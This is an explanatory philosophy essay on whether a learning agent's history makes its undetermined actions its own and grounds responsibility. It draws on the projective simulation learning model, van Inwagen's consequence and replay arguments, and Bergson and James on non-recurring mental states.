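# Can an Agent's Learned History Make It Responsible for What It Does Now?

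## The question and the distinctions it needs

If experience has shaped an agent, does that history help make its present actions its own, and could it ever make the agent responsible for them? The first part of this question belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens in or to its body. The second part belongs to the philosophy of responsibility, which studies when an agent is a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification.

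*A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) describes a cat sitting on the floor while its owner types at a sunny desk. The cat remembers the warmth of the sunlit patch, the attention it got when it interrupted the typing, and the times its owner brushed it off, and these memories bear on what it does next. Suppose that jumping onto the desk has mostly turned out well for the cat over several months, and that this morning it jumps. A kitten that had never been on a desk might make the same jump. Does the older cat's past make its jump more fully its own doing than the kitten's? Or does the past only explain how the cat came to be as it is now, so that only its present condition matters?

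Hardly anyone would blame the cat morally, and the philosopher Müller and the physicist Briegel do not suggest it. To discuss responsibility, we also need an example with a person. Suppose a commuter has learned, over about the same months, that shoving gets him a seat on the bus, and this morning he shoves.

### Four steps from memory to responsibility

The idea that a learned history could make an agent responsible depends on four claims, each of which needs its own defence:

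1. Memory records history. Past events have left traces in the agent that affect how it responds now.
2. The record gives the agent a developing identity. The traces add up to something that we can call what this agent has become.
3. That identity makes the agent's actions attributable to it. The jump is the cat's doing because it comes out of what the cat has become.
4. Attribution supports responsibility. Because the shove is the commuter's doing, he is a fitting target of blame for it.

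An argument from learned history to responsibility can fail at any step. A footpath worn into a lawn records where people have walked and affects where the next person walks, but it is not an agent. Räz (2016) makes the general point in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that a learning agent's behaviour must depend on its history, but that this dependence does not by itself give anything control over what it does. Even someone who accepts that a cat's jump is entirely the cat's doing may see nothing to blame.

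Müller and Briegel argue only for attribution. They leave open whether moral cases involve some further difficulty, so getting from their model of a learning agent to responsibility requires a separate argument.

### Attribution and responsibility

*Attribution* means counting an event as something the agent did. Müller and Briegel illustrate this with two ways a cat can annoy its owner. If the cat sheds hair on a dark carpet, the owner brushes the cat or changes its diet. If it sits on the keyboard, the owner tries to teach it not to. The cat's body causes the trouble both times, but only the sitting calls for treating the cat as an individual that wants things and can learn from feedback. Attribution therefore requires more than causing an event, which even a stone can do when it breaks a window.

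*Responsibility* requires that an action be attributable to the agent, and perhaps more. Someone who steps on your toes on a bus may have been pushed by another passenger, in which case he did not act. He may have been absent-minded, so that he could have controlled and avoided the movement but did not intend it. Or he may have stepped on your toes deliberately, to hurt you or to alert you to a pickpocket. Müller and Briegel reserve moral attribution for the deliberate cases, though they admit that real life is less clear-cut. People at a concert may resent someone for coughing, even though coughing is a reflex, because he knew he had a cold and came anyway. A natural reading is that he is to blame for his decision to come rather than for the cough. There are also several kinds of responsibility, which may have different requirements.

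### Two kinds of identity, and two times at which to blame

The word "identity" in the second step can mean two things. *Numerical identity* is being the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. The kitten that arrived last spring and the cat on the desk today are numerically identical. *Historical identity* is what an agent has become through experience and learning, as carried in its memory and dispositions. The kitten and the cat differ a good deal in this respect. An illness that erased all the cat's memories of the desk would change its historical identity again, but not its numerical identity. When people say a reformed thief is not the man he was, they mean that his historical identity has changed, although he is numerically the same man the police still want to question.

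The four steps concern historical identity. The dispute over what makes a person numerically the same over time is separate, and it matters mainly when someone is blamed long after the act.

The other distinction is between being responsible for an action at the time and still being responsible for it later. If we ask whether the commuter is responsible for the shove as he shoves, the history that might matter is whatever came before it. If we ask whether he is still responsible ten years later, when he has learned better manners and barely remembers the bus, the years after the shove may matter too. An agent can unlearn what it has learned, so the learning that helped make an action its own may later make it quite unlike the agent that acted. Deciding whether the commuter was responsible when he acted therefore does not automatically settle whether he still is.

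### Determinism and free action

A dispute about whether the future is open lies behind much of the argument about agency. Four terms from that dispute recur throughout.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives the standard definition, that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with the laws, entails a complete description at every other time. Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future, because nobody may be able to know the laws. It also allows memory and deliberation to affect what an agent does. The cat's memory of the warm patch can cause the jump in a deterministic world too, and without the memory the cat might have stayed on the floor. This differs from fate, under which the cat would end up on the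 desk whatever it remembered or wanted.

*Indeterminism* is the view that determinism is false and that, at some times, more than one future is really possible. An indeterministic world may still have laws that give each outcome a definite probability, and an event can have causes that do not guarantee it. If the cat's memories made a jump very likely without making it certain, and the cat jumped, the memories would still be among the causes. Quantum mechanics is the usual reason for thinking that our world is indeterministic, although it has deterministic interpretations. Müller and Briegel think there are good reasons to assume indeterminism, but their 2018 argument requires only that it be possible.

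*Compatibilism* is the view that free and responsible action is possible even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he has the will to do. Later compatibilists added that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample. Danielle has a condition that makes her unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks the black one. She would have picked the blond puppy had she wanted it, but she could not have wanted it, so she could not have picked it. Many compatibilists have since taken a different approach, which Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one example, Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own, unaware that a man named Black is ready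 to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones seems responsible, yet it also seems he could not have done otherwise. If so, responsibility does not require alternatives, but philosophers still disagree about whether the example works.

*Libertarianism* (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that there is free action and that it requires indeterminism. Indeterminism alone does not make an action free, and libertarians disagree about what else is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sorts their theories by how free actions come about. Some libertarians say that free actions need no cause. Others say that the agent's reasons and other mental events cause the action without guaranteeing it. Still others say that the agent herself causes it, which they distinguish from causation by events within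 her.

As Müller and Briegel point out, this vocabulary is lopsided. It has a name for the claim that freedom is compatible with determinism and none for the claim that freedom is compatible with indeterminism. Asking both questions gives four positions:

| | Compatible with indeterminism | Incompatible with indeterminism |
|---|---|---|
| **Compatible with determinism** | Free agency is possible either way | Free agency is possible only under determinism |
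| **Incompatible with determinism** | Free agency is possible only under indeterminism | Free agency is impossible |

Their own thesis is only that free agency is compatible with indeterminism. Libertarians need that claim, and so do compatibilists who would rather human freedom not depend on whether physics turns out to be deterministic.

### The dilemma of agency

The bottom right-hand corner of the table is harder to avoid than it looks. Whether or not determinism is true, there is a serious argument that nobody really does anything.

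If determinism is true, the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, already entailed that the commuter would shove this morning. His body is part of the causal sequence, but he himself seems to add nothing. The best-known version of this thought is the *consequence argument* in Peter van Inwagen's 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. Nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, our present acts follow from the two together, so nobody has any say over our present acts either.

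The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out his formal version. Let H describe the whole state of the world at some time before there were agents, let L state all the laws, and let P be any truth you like, such as that the commuter shoves. The box □ means "it is logically necessary that", and ⊃ means "if … then". N*p* means that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Van Inwagen uses two rules. Alpha allows the step from □*p* to N*p*. Beta allows the step from N*p* and N(*p* ⊃ *q*) to N*q*. The proof then runs:

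1. □((H & L) ⊃ P), by the definition of determinism
2. □(H ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from line 1 by logic
3. N(H ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from line 2 by Alpha
4. NH, because no one has a choice about the distant past
5. N(L ⊃ P), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta
6. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta

The argument depends mostly on Beta, which is invalid in its original form. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed this in 1996 with a fair coin that nobody tosses, though someone could have. No one has a choice about the coin's not landing heads, since no one can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. If Beta were valid, it would follow that no one has a choice about the coin's landing neither way. But someone did have that choice, because tossing the coin would have made it land one way or the other. Van Inwagen conceded the point and strengthened the operator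 to mean that no one can do anything such that, if she did it, *p* *might* be false. A tossed coin might land heads, so the counterexample no longer works, and the premises about the past and the laws look as plausible as before.

David Lewis raised a deeper objection to those premises. Suppose that in a deterministic world Lewis kept his hand down during a vote. Had he raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. It does not follow that he could have changed the past or broken a law by raising his hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example, in which I would be richer than I am if I were dancing on the French Riviera right now, but going there to dance would not make me rich. If Lewis is right, the argument is persuasive because people confuse the ordinary ability to raise a hand with the incredible ability to change the past or break a law.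 Incompatibilists are not persuaded by his reply, and the question remains open, but compatibilists have had to explain their position since the argument appeared.

Learning does not obviously avoid this side of the dilemma, because if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature also entailed everything the commuter ever learned.

Suppose that determinism is false and that, given exactly the same past and laws, the cat might have walked away. Then nothing about the cat before the jump explains why it jumped rather than left. The difference looks like luck, and an agent does not seem to control what happens by luck. A random process in the commuter's brain would not make the shove any more his. Van Inwagen's *replay argument* strengthens this worry by imagining the same moment rerun many times with varying results.

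The main answers differ on what history can do. Müller and Briegel respond to the charge of luck by arguing that an undetermined action can still be the agent's own if it comes from a memory shaped by the agent's own experience. According to *historicism*, responsibility depends partly on how the agent came to be as it is. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold a historicist view of what it takes for an agent to own the mechanism behind its actions. Räz applies this idea to agency itself and concludes that a newborn is not an agent because it has not yet learned anything. On the *present-state view*, only the agent's make-up at the time of action counts, so two commuters who are exactly alike when they shove are equally responsible, whatever their pasts. Impossibilists such as Galen Strawson deny that creatures like us could be free in the sense responsibility requires,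 whether or not determinism is true and however much we have learned.

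## How a learning agent's memory records its past, and whether a situation can recur

Müller and Briegel base their argument on a model of a learning agent called *projective simulation*. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2012) proposed the model for robots and programs that draw on past experience before they act. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) applies a generalised version to quantum learning models. The basic model is small enough that we can work out by hand what its memory keeps of the past and what it loses. That lets us check the first two of the four steps from memory to responsibility.

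### From an input to an action

The agent's memory is a network of *clips*. A clip is a remembered or invented fragment of perception or action. Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2015), in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, give "seeing a red ball" and "kicking a ball" as examples. Arrows run from clip to clip, and each arrow has a weight. If the cat on the floor worked this way, a decision would go as follows:

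1. The cat sees the sunny desk, and this input excites the matching clip.
2. The excitation hops at random to a neighbouring clip, more often along heavier connections. It might go to the warmth of the sunlit patch, and from there to the owner's hand brushing the cat off.
3. The walk ends when the excitation reaches a clip for an action, such as jumping. The cat then jumps.
4. The jump turns out well or badly. A reward adds weight to the connections that the walk used, which makes the cat more likely to go the same way next time.
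5. In some versions of the model, the network also gains new clips, either from new inputs or by combining and varying old clips.

The model is named for its second step, in which the excitation can pass through remembered scenes before the body moves. The agent thus runs through fragments of its past as a stand-in for what might happen next. It does not calculate the value of each option and pick the best one. Briegel and De las Cuevas stress that the excitation only hops at random, so two identical agents with the same input may do different things.

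They call this memory "episodic", the psychologists' word for memory of particular events, but they warn that it is much more primitive than the human kind. It does not encode time, so the agent cannot date an experience, and a clip does not have to stand for an event. According to *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, which describes a recent variant, a clip can have its meaning from the start or acquire it gradually through experience.

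### How rewards change the weights

In the simplest version, each input clip connects directly to every action clip. Let h(s,a) be the weight of the connection from input s to action a. When the agent receives s, the probability that it does a is that connection's share of the total weight:

p(a|s) = h(s,a) / Σ h(s,a′)

The sum runs over all the available actions a′. Every weight starts at 1, so a new agent acts at random. After each round, every weight in the network moves towards 1 by the rule

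h → h − γ(h − 1)

and the connection that the agent has just used also gains the reward λ, which is 0 if the action failed. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the agent forgets.

Suppose the cat can either jump or stay, and that it never forgets (γ = 0). Each successful jump earns a reward of 1.

| Rewards for jumping | Weight of "jump" | Weight of "stay" | Probability of jumping |
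|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 |

The first reward raises the probability by 17 percentage points, and the tenth would raise it by less than one. Failure, such as the owner brushing the cat off the desk, changes no weights in this case because the basic rule has rewards but no punishments. Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues point out in *Projective simulation with generalization* (2017) that the agent can handle negative rewards if it computes its probabilities from exponentials of the weights instead.

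Forgetting limits what the agent can learn, because no weight can rise above 1 + λ/γ. With γ = 0.1 and a reward of λ = 1, the limit is 11, so the cat's probability of jumping stays below 11/12 no matter how often jumping works.

### The invasion game

Briegel and De las Cuevas tested the model on a simple game. A defender guards a row of doors against an attacker. Before each move the attacker shows an arrow, and the defender goes left or right. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the door the attacker is heading for. The arrows mean nothing to the defender at first, so it blocks half the attacks by luck.

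They ran the game with several forgetting rates and averaged each learning curve over 1,000 agents. During the first 250 rounds the agents learned to follow the arrows. Agents that never forgot approached a perfect score, and those that forgot faster levelled off lower. At round 250 the attacker inverted the arrows, so that left now meant right. Räz, who uses the game to argue that control has to come from learning, reports that on one of the curves the agents went from blocking over 90% of attacks to under 10%. After more rounds they returned to their earlier rate.

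An agent without a memory would have kept blocking half the attacks. These agents did much worse because they were still acting on 250 rounds of experience that no longer applied. When the attacker instead switched from red arrows to blue ones, the agents had no old habits to overcome and learned the new symbols from scratch.

The agents that forgot slowly also took longer to recover from the inversion, and the two-action case shows why. Suppose a defender with γ = 0 has earned nine rewards for going left at a left arrow, so its weights are 10 and 1. After the inversion, it earns a reward only when it goes right, which it does at first only one time in eleven. Under the rules, it will need to see that arrow about 37 more times, on average, before the two weights are equal. It will then go left and right equally often, as a new agent does, but it will respond differently to its next reward.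 Its weights will be 10 and 10 rather than 1 and 1, so that reward will raise the probability of the rewarded move to only 52%, compared with 67% for a new agent.

### Can the same situation return?

Briegel and Müller make the stronger claim that this kind of memory guarantees "for all practical purposes" that the agent will never be in the same situation twice, because its internal state records its history. They think it therefore makes sense to see the agent's identity as developing historically.

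A situation is an input together with the internal state in which the agent receives it. So in the basic model, a situation recurs if the agent receives the same input again with the same weights. Below, we check whether that happens by deriving results from the published rules, not from experiments.

If γ = 0, a round without a reward changes no weights, so it leaves the agent exactly as it was. When the same input comes again, the situation has recurred. For an agent that has never had a reward, this is true at any forgetting rate, because all its weights are still 1 and forgetting can't lower them any further. In the first round of the invasion game, about half the agents miss the attacker, and about half of those see the same arrow in the second round. So around 250 of the 1,000 agents should have been in the same situation twice by round two.

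A reward, by contrast, raises weights. If γ = 0, weights never go down, so an agent that has just earned a reward can never return to any of its earlier states. A skilled defender earns a reward in nearly every round, so its situations hardly ever recur, and Briegel and Müller's claim fits it well.

However, the weights record only a running total. With γ = 0, each weight equals 1 plus all the reward that its connection has ever earned, in whatever order. Suppose a defender blocks twenty attacks in a row, ten after a left arrow and ten after a right arrow. All 184,756 possible orders of the arrows lead to the same four weights. Any number of failures in between would not change the weights either. Two agents with different histories can therefore be in the same state, and nobody could tell from that state which history an agent had.

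Forgetting makes order matter, because recent rewards count for more than old ones. If γ = 0.1, each round multiplies what is left of a past reward by 9/10. With exact arithmetic, an agent that has earned at least one unit reward can never return to an earlier state. Its first reward keeps getting older, so returning to the same weight would require two different sets of powers of 9/10 with the same sum. No such sets exist, because if we write the difference between the sums over a common denominator and cancel any shared factors of 9, every term in the numerator except one is divisible by 9, so the difference cannot be zero.

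But this distinction soon becomes too small to matter in practice. After 44 unrewarded rounds, less than 1% of a unit reward is left (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). If one reward raised the cat's probability of jumping from 50% to 67%, the probability would by then have fallen to 50.2%. To tell this cat from a new one by its behaviour, an observer would need roughly 170,000 choices, each from a fresh copy of the cat. A computer that stores weights to sixteen digits would stop registering any change within a few hundred rounds.

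The traces last longer when the agent forgets more slowly. Mautner and colleagues typically set γ at around 0.02, and at that rate a reward's trace takes 228 unrewarded rounds to fall below 1% of its original size. At the other extreme, when γ = 1, the rule resets every weight to 1 before adding any new reward. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) describes this as essentially resetting the agent to its initial weights after every step.

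The claim therefore holds for an agent that keeps earning rewards, and it fails for one that has earned none or has had a long time to forget. An agent can still have a historical identity if some moments repeat, because that identity requires the past to make a lasting difference to what the agent does. If the cat faces the same desk twice in exactly the same state, its weights still carry what it has learned, and its jump still depends on them. Never repeating a moment isn't enough to give something a historical identity, since even a footpath may never return exactly to an earlier condition.

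### What richer memory changes

More elaborate versions of the model store more than a total of rewards. In one of them, each connection has a tag recording whether it earned a reward the last time the agent used it. If the walk reaches an action through a connection whose last use went unrewarded, the agent starts the walk again, up to a limit of R tries. Briegel and De las Cuevas give the probability of ending up with the right action as 1 − (1 − p)^R, where p is the probability on a single try, so a second try raises it from 2/3 to 8/9. The tags make order matter even when γ = 0, because a success followed by a failure leaves a different tag from a failure followed by a success. But each tag holds only the latest outcome.

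Mautner and colleagues add a fading "glow" to recently used connections, so that a later reward also strengthens the steps that led up to it. They tested this in a game where two ships arrive one after the other. Blocking the first ship earns a reward of 1, while letting it pass and blocking the second earns 5. Agents without the glow mostly took the smaller reward, but agents with a suitable amount of it learned to wait. Mautner and colleagues say that the glow gives the memory an implicit notion of time without a clock. The glow also makes recurrence rarer, because it fades in every round, with or without a reward. But for tasks that come in separate episodes, *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* says that the glow must be reset to zero at the start of each episode, which makes recurrence possible again.

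Adding new clips is a bigger change than adjusting weights because it alters the network itself. An agent's history can therefore give it new options as well as change the odds among old ones. In another version of the invasion game, a defender that had learned to move right and up met an attacker that moved diagonally. Moving right or up earned a partial reward, so both connections grew strong. The network then merged the two action clips into a new one, and the defender discovered diagonal movement, which earned four times as much.

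While a network is gaining clips and losing none, it cannot return to an earlier state. But this growth may not last long. Melnikov and colleagues describe a driver who sees signals that each combine one of two colours with one of two arrows. Whenever two signals share a feature, the network adds a *wildcard* clip for it, such as "any green signal". Once the driver has seen all four combinations, which takes four rounds in their example, the network stops gaining clips and only its weights keep changing.

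They also consider an agent whose situation never recurs. At every step it sees an arrow on a background of a new colour and is rewarded for following the arrow. In the basic version of the model, each reward strengthens a connection that the agent will never use again. With n possible directions, it therefore succeeds only 1/n of the time, which is no better than chance, even after infinitely many rounds. An agent with wildcard clips can ignore the colour, and its success rate rises to (1 + 2n)/(n(n + 2)), which is 62.5% for two directions. An agent can therefore learn from its past only if something in that past recurs, or if it treats different situations as the same.

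Agents built on language models can keep a much fuller record. *SimSkill* (2026) describes a traffic simulation agent that stores a time-stamped episode for every task it attempts. As long as nobody deletes anything, this archive preserves the order of events and never returns to an earlier condition. But an agent's internal state includes only what affects how it will respond, so it excludes any episode that the agent never looks up again and that changed nothing else in its memory. The agent also condenses its episodes into reusable skills and general knowledge, which leaves out some of their detail.

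### Bergson and James on states that never return

Long before there were learning machines, William James argued that a creature with memory can never be in exactly the same mental state twice. He made the case in the chapter on the stream of thought in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). When the same note is played again, he wrote, we hear it differently. Similarly, the grass outside the window looks the same green to us in the sun and in the shade, although a painter would have to use dark brown for one part and bright yellow for another. James thought we overlook how much our sensations of the grass differ because we care about the grass itself.

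James's main argument was that we could have exactly the same sensation twice only if our brain had not been modified in between, and experience modifies the brain all the time. If a total brain state did recur, he wrote, all the states in between would have to have been "pure nonentities". An unrewarded round with γ = 0 is such a nonentity. James's premise is plausible for a living brain, but partly because a brain tires and ages even when it learns nothing. His argument therefore supports the claim that brain states never repeat, but it doesn't show that the creature's experience is what makes them different.

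In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Henri Bergson argues that to live through a moment again, we would first have to erase the memory of everything that came after it. His example is looking twice at an object that does not move, from the same angle and in the same light. The second look still differs from the first, because memory carries something of the first look into it. Bergson compares the mind to a snowball that grows as it rolls. Circumstances may be the same, but they act on a person who is at a new moment of his history.

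Bergson compares memory to a snowball that only grows, and his argument that a situation can never recur depends on memory keeping everything. In projective simulation, the agent's weights can also shrink. With a forgetting rate of γ = 0.1, an experience loses nearly all its effect on the weights within a few dozen rounds.

Bergson had already used the idea against determinism in *Time and Free Will* (1889). Determinists say that the same causes always produce the same effects. Bergson answered that this principle doesn't apply to the deeper states of a mind, because the same inner cause never occurs twice. He also imagined a philosopher, Paul, who tries to predict what Peter will choose and so needs to know exactly how much each of Peter's past experiences weighs with him. No summary of those experiences would be enough. Paul would have to live through all of them just as Peter did, and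 then he would be Peter.

The defender runs on projective simulation, so anyone who knows its four weights and the arrow it has just seen can calculate the exact probability of its next move without knowing anything about its past. Bergson could answer that people are not like this, and the model doesn't rule that out. But the model shows that an agent's past can shape what it does without surviving in full.

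### Histories and states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from rewards, and it has a formal version of this contrast. An agent's *history* is the complete sequence of its inputs, actions and rewards. It gets longer with every round, so it can never repeat, just as a list of 101 items can never be the same as a list of 100. The *agent state* is what the agent has computed from its history and kept. It changes by a rule of the form

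new state = u(old state, latest experience)

where u can throw information away. If u ignores some experiences, or treats different ones alike, then two histories can lead to the same state and a state can come back.

An agent with a finite memory has finitely many states, so at least one must recur if the agent runs forever. But even a 1,000-bit memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far more than any agent could go through, so recurrence isn't guaranteed within an agent's lifetime. When a state does recur in that time, it is usually because the memory has discarded something.

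Briegel and De las Cuevas write that, in general, an agent's next action could depend on every input and action in its life. In projective simulation, their model, this history changes the agent's internal state, which determines the probabilities of future actions. Mautner and colleagues explain that their agent would have done better at the ship game with its whole history, but they did not provide it because each additional ship doubles the number of possible sequences of blocking and not blocking, and a finite agent soon runs out of memory for them.

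Researchers call a summary of the past a *Markov state* if it contains everything that bears on what happens next, even if it leaves out a great deal else. Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues (2020), in *On the convergence of projective-simulation–based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes*, distinguish this from a percept, which is the input the agent receives and may leave out something important. For example, two corridors in a maze can look the same but lead to different places.

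The word "state" can mislead here, because in reinforcement learning it often refers to the agent's surroundings, such as its position in the maze. An agent may return to the same position thousands of times with different weights each time, so its situation does not recur in the sense that matters for Briegel and Müller. These returns still make learning possible. The standard proofs that learning methods reach the best behaviour assume that the agent tries every action in every such state infinitely often.

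For a modified version of projective simulation, in tasks with separate episodes, Boyajian and colleagues prove that the values from which the agent computes its choices settle down over time. New experiences therefore change its behaviour less and less. Even if its situations never repeat exactly, the differences between them come to have little effect on what it does.

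## The case that a learned history makes an undetermined action the agent's own

Rewards and memories change how likely a learning agent is to take an action, but they don't determine whether it does unless the probability reaches 0 or 1. Suppose the cat on the floor has a 6/7 chance of jumping onto the desk, and it jumps. Its past explains the 6/7, but it is less clear that its past makes this jump its own doing. Peter van Inwagen's replay argument relies on this gap between explaining the odds of an action and making the action the agent's own.

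### Alice and the thousand replays

Van Inwagen published the argument in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). He had dismissed an older version in 1983, and McCall and Lowe, in *Indeterminist Free Will* (2005), find it somewhat surprising that he came to think a new version works. In van Inwagen's example, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth in a difficult situation. She seriously considers both and tells the truth, and nothing before her decision made it inevitable.

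Now suppose that God returns the universe 1,000 times to the exact state it was in shortly before Alice decided, and lets it run forward each time. In McCall and Lowe's retelling, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 507 times. Anyone watching would conclude that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance, with a probability of about one half either way. But nothing distinguishes the original run from the replays, so her original truth-telling was a matter of chance too. Van Inwagen asks how anyone could determine the outcome of such a process. If Alice couldn't, she did not choose freely.

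The worry also arises when the split is uneven. If the cat jumps in 857 replays out of 1,000, the watcher will expect a jump next time, but will still see the outcome as the roll of a loaded die. Learning can bring some of an agent's responses so close to certainty that the worry hardly arises, which Müller and Briegel compare to building a firm character, but they still need an answer for actions that remain less certain.

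### Three replies

Briegel and Müller answered the argument in 2015. They first object that van Inwagen describes the whole deliberation as one leap from a state of the universe to a decision. Because this description leaves the agent out, they argue, the decision looks like something that merely happened to her. An agent that runs on projective simulation gets from input to action by many small hops through its memory, rather than by working out its overall odds and then tossing a weighted coin. Briegel and Müller agree that it would be odd to credit an agent with the result of such a toss.

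They also argue that the hops make sense in light of the agent's past. Each hop is random, and nobody can explain why it went one way rather than another. But the agent's earlier actions and their results shaped the probabilities of the hops, and the result of this action will change those probabilities again.

Their remaining reply is that an exact replay is not well defined for a real agent, because its surroundings can affect it. In one replay a cosmic ray might hit the agent and alter its memory. If the world is indeterministic, we can't leave the ray out of the replays just because none hit the agent the first time. The agent's memory therefore doesn't determine the odds by itself, and we would have to describe the whole universe to get them.

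The point about cosmic rays does little against van Inwagen's argument, because his God resets the whole universe, so a ray that may or may not arrive is just one more undetermined event. Even if the overall odds did not exist, Alice could still have lied given exactly the same past, which is enough to raise the worry. Briegel and Müller prefer not to rely on the cosmic-ray reply alone.

Van Inwagen stipulates that the situation is the same, including the agent's internal state. So it also doesn't help that an agent with this kind of memory may hardly ever face the same situation twice in the course of its life. It makes no difference that only God could arrange such a repetition for Alice, and for a computer program, a saved copy of its memory would be enough. The case for attribution therefore has to depend on the process inside the agent and on the history behind it.

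### How the cat comes to jump

Müller and Briegel worked out a small example of that process in 2018. They call the contents of the cat's clips "considerations", without implying that the cat reflects on them. There are three, and the sight of the sunny desk always brings up the first:

1. The cat remembers the warmth of the sunlit patch. It then either jumps or goes on to the second consideration.
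2. It remembers getting attention when it interrupted the typing. It then either jumps or goes on to the third.
3. It remembers its owner brushing it off the desk. It then either walks away or returns to the first.

To keep the arithmetic simple, they make the two possibilities equally likely at every fork. The cat therefore jumps from the first consideration with probability 1/2 and from the second with probability 1/4. It walks away with probability 1/8, and with the remaining 1/8 it is back at the warmth and everything starts over. If P is its overall probability of jumping,

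P = 1/2 + 1/4 + P/8

so P = 6/7, and the probability of walking away is 1/7. The first step, from seeing the desk to remembering the warmth, always happens. Each step after that has an even chance of being the last, which adds two more on average, so the cat deliberates for three steps on average. Jumps take about 2.76 steps on average and walking away takes about 4.43, since the cat needs longer to get round to the memory that puts it off.

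Of every seven replays, on average, the cat jumps in four because it thought of warmth, jumps in two because it thought of attention, and walks away in one because it remembered the owner's hand. A count of outcomes alone would show only six jumps for every walk. Müller and Briegel argue that the path explains the individual action, and that van Inwagen's statistics leave it out.

The equal weights hide some of what learning does. Suppose we apply the reward rule from projective simulation to this network, starting every weight at 1 and letting the cat forget nothing. Three times, the cat goes from warmth to attention, jumps, and earns a reward of 1. The connections it used now have a weight of 4, and their rivals still have a weight of 1. The outcomes change as follows:

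| Last consideration | Action | Before the rewards | After the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Jump | 4/7 (57%) | 5/23 (22%) |
| Attention | Jump | 2/7 (29%) | 16/23 (70%) |
| Being brushed off | Walk away | 1/7 (14%) | 2/23 (9%) |

The cat's overall chance of jumping rises only from 86% to 91%, but attention now prompts about three quarters of its jumps instead of one third. Counting jumps would not reveal this large change in why the cat jumps. Before the rewards, an owner who wanted a clear keyboard might have done best to close the blinds, but afterwards it would be better to ignore the cat.

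Other weights would make the cat as evenly balanced as Alice. It jumps half the time if its chance of jumping straight from warmth or attention is about 24.5%, and its chance of walking away after remembering the owner's hand is about 75.5%. Müller and Briegel say that even this cat is not in effect tossing a fair coin. A coin would give the same statistics, but the action would no longer be connected to the cat's considerations. There would also be no path for a reward to strengthen, so the cat could not learn from the result.

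### Jumping or thinking again

Müller and Briegel (2016), in *Stochastic libertarianism*, trace van Inwagen's mistake to neglect of timing. In the replay argument, jumping and walking away appear to be alternatives for the same moment. In the network of their example cat they never are, because a jump can come after two, three, five or six steps, and so on, while walking away takes four, seven or ten. When the cat has attention in mind, it can jump or go on to remember being brushed off. It cannot walk away directly from that thought, and doing so would make little sense. The immediate alternative to acting is therefore usually to deliberate further, and the cat may still make the same jump three steps later.

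Müller and Briegel grant that the timing is special to this network. If the sight of the desk could also lead straight to the memory of the owner's hand, both actions would be possible after two steps, though still from different considerations. They also distinguish the cat's continuing to deliberate, which is just part of the random process, from deciding to deliberate. If someone who wants to send an angry text message makes herself reconsider, that would be a separate action with its own process.

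This fairly corrects the picture of Alice poised between a truth and a lie at a single instant, but the objector can start the replay later. The cat's chance of eventually jumping is 6/7 when it is thinking of warmth, 5/7 when it is thinking of attention, and 3/7 when it is thinking of the owner's hand. Suppose God resets the universe to a moment when the cat is thinking of attention. In half of the replays it jumps at once, and in the other half it remembers the hand and its chance of jumping drops to 3/7. Nothing about the cat explains why the memory came up in one run and not in another. There is still luck, but it now affects what occurs to the cat instead of directly affecting what the cat does.

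That may be an improvement, since we attribute people's actions to them even though they don't usually choose what comes to mind. It is less reassuring if Alice's honesty depended on whether a particular memory happened to come to mind in time.

### Jane's holiday

McCall and Lowe also answer van Inwagen by looking inside the deliberation, but they would not be satisfied with a random walk. They replace Alice with Jane, borrowed from the libertarian Robert Kane, who is choosing between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. Jane prefers surfing to rafting and is about to settle on Hawaii when a photograph of the Grand Canyon makes her think of trail-riding. Then she finds that a beach house on Maui costs less than two weeks of horses and steak barbecues, so she chooses Hawaii. If God replayed this 1,000 times, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times. McCall and Lowe say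 that none of these would be chance decisions, because Jane could justify every step to a friend, whichever way she went.

So far this is close to what Müller and Briegel say about the cat. But McCall and Lowe think the form of the indeterminism matters. Suppose a random event early in Alice's deliberation makes her think either of a good reason to lie or of a good reason to tell the truth. If her choice follows that reason, van Inwagen can apply his argument to the random event. If her choice doesn't follow it, whether she acts on a reason at all is a matter of chance. Adding any number of such events changes nothing, they argue.

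This is awkward for projective simulation, in which random hops decide which consideration comes up next. Müller and Briegel could point out that McCall and Lowe discuss chance events added to an otherwise deterministic deliberation, whereas their own model is random throughout. But the difficulty comes from the randomness of the event itself, so making the rest of the process random too does not obviously help.

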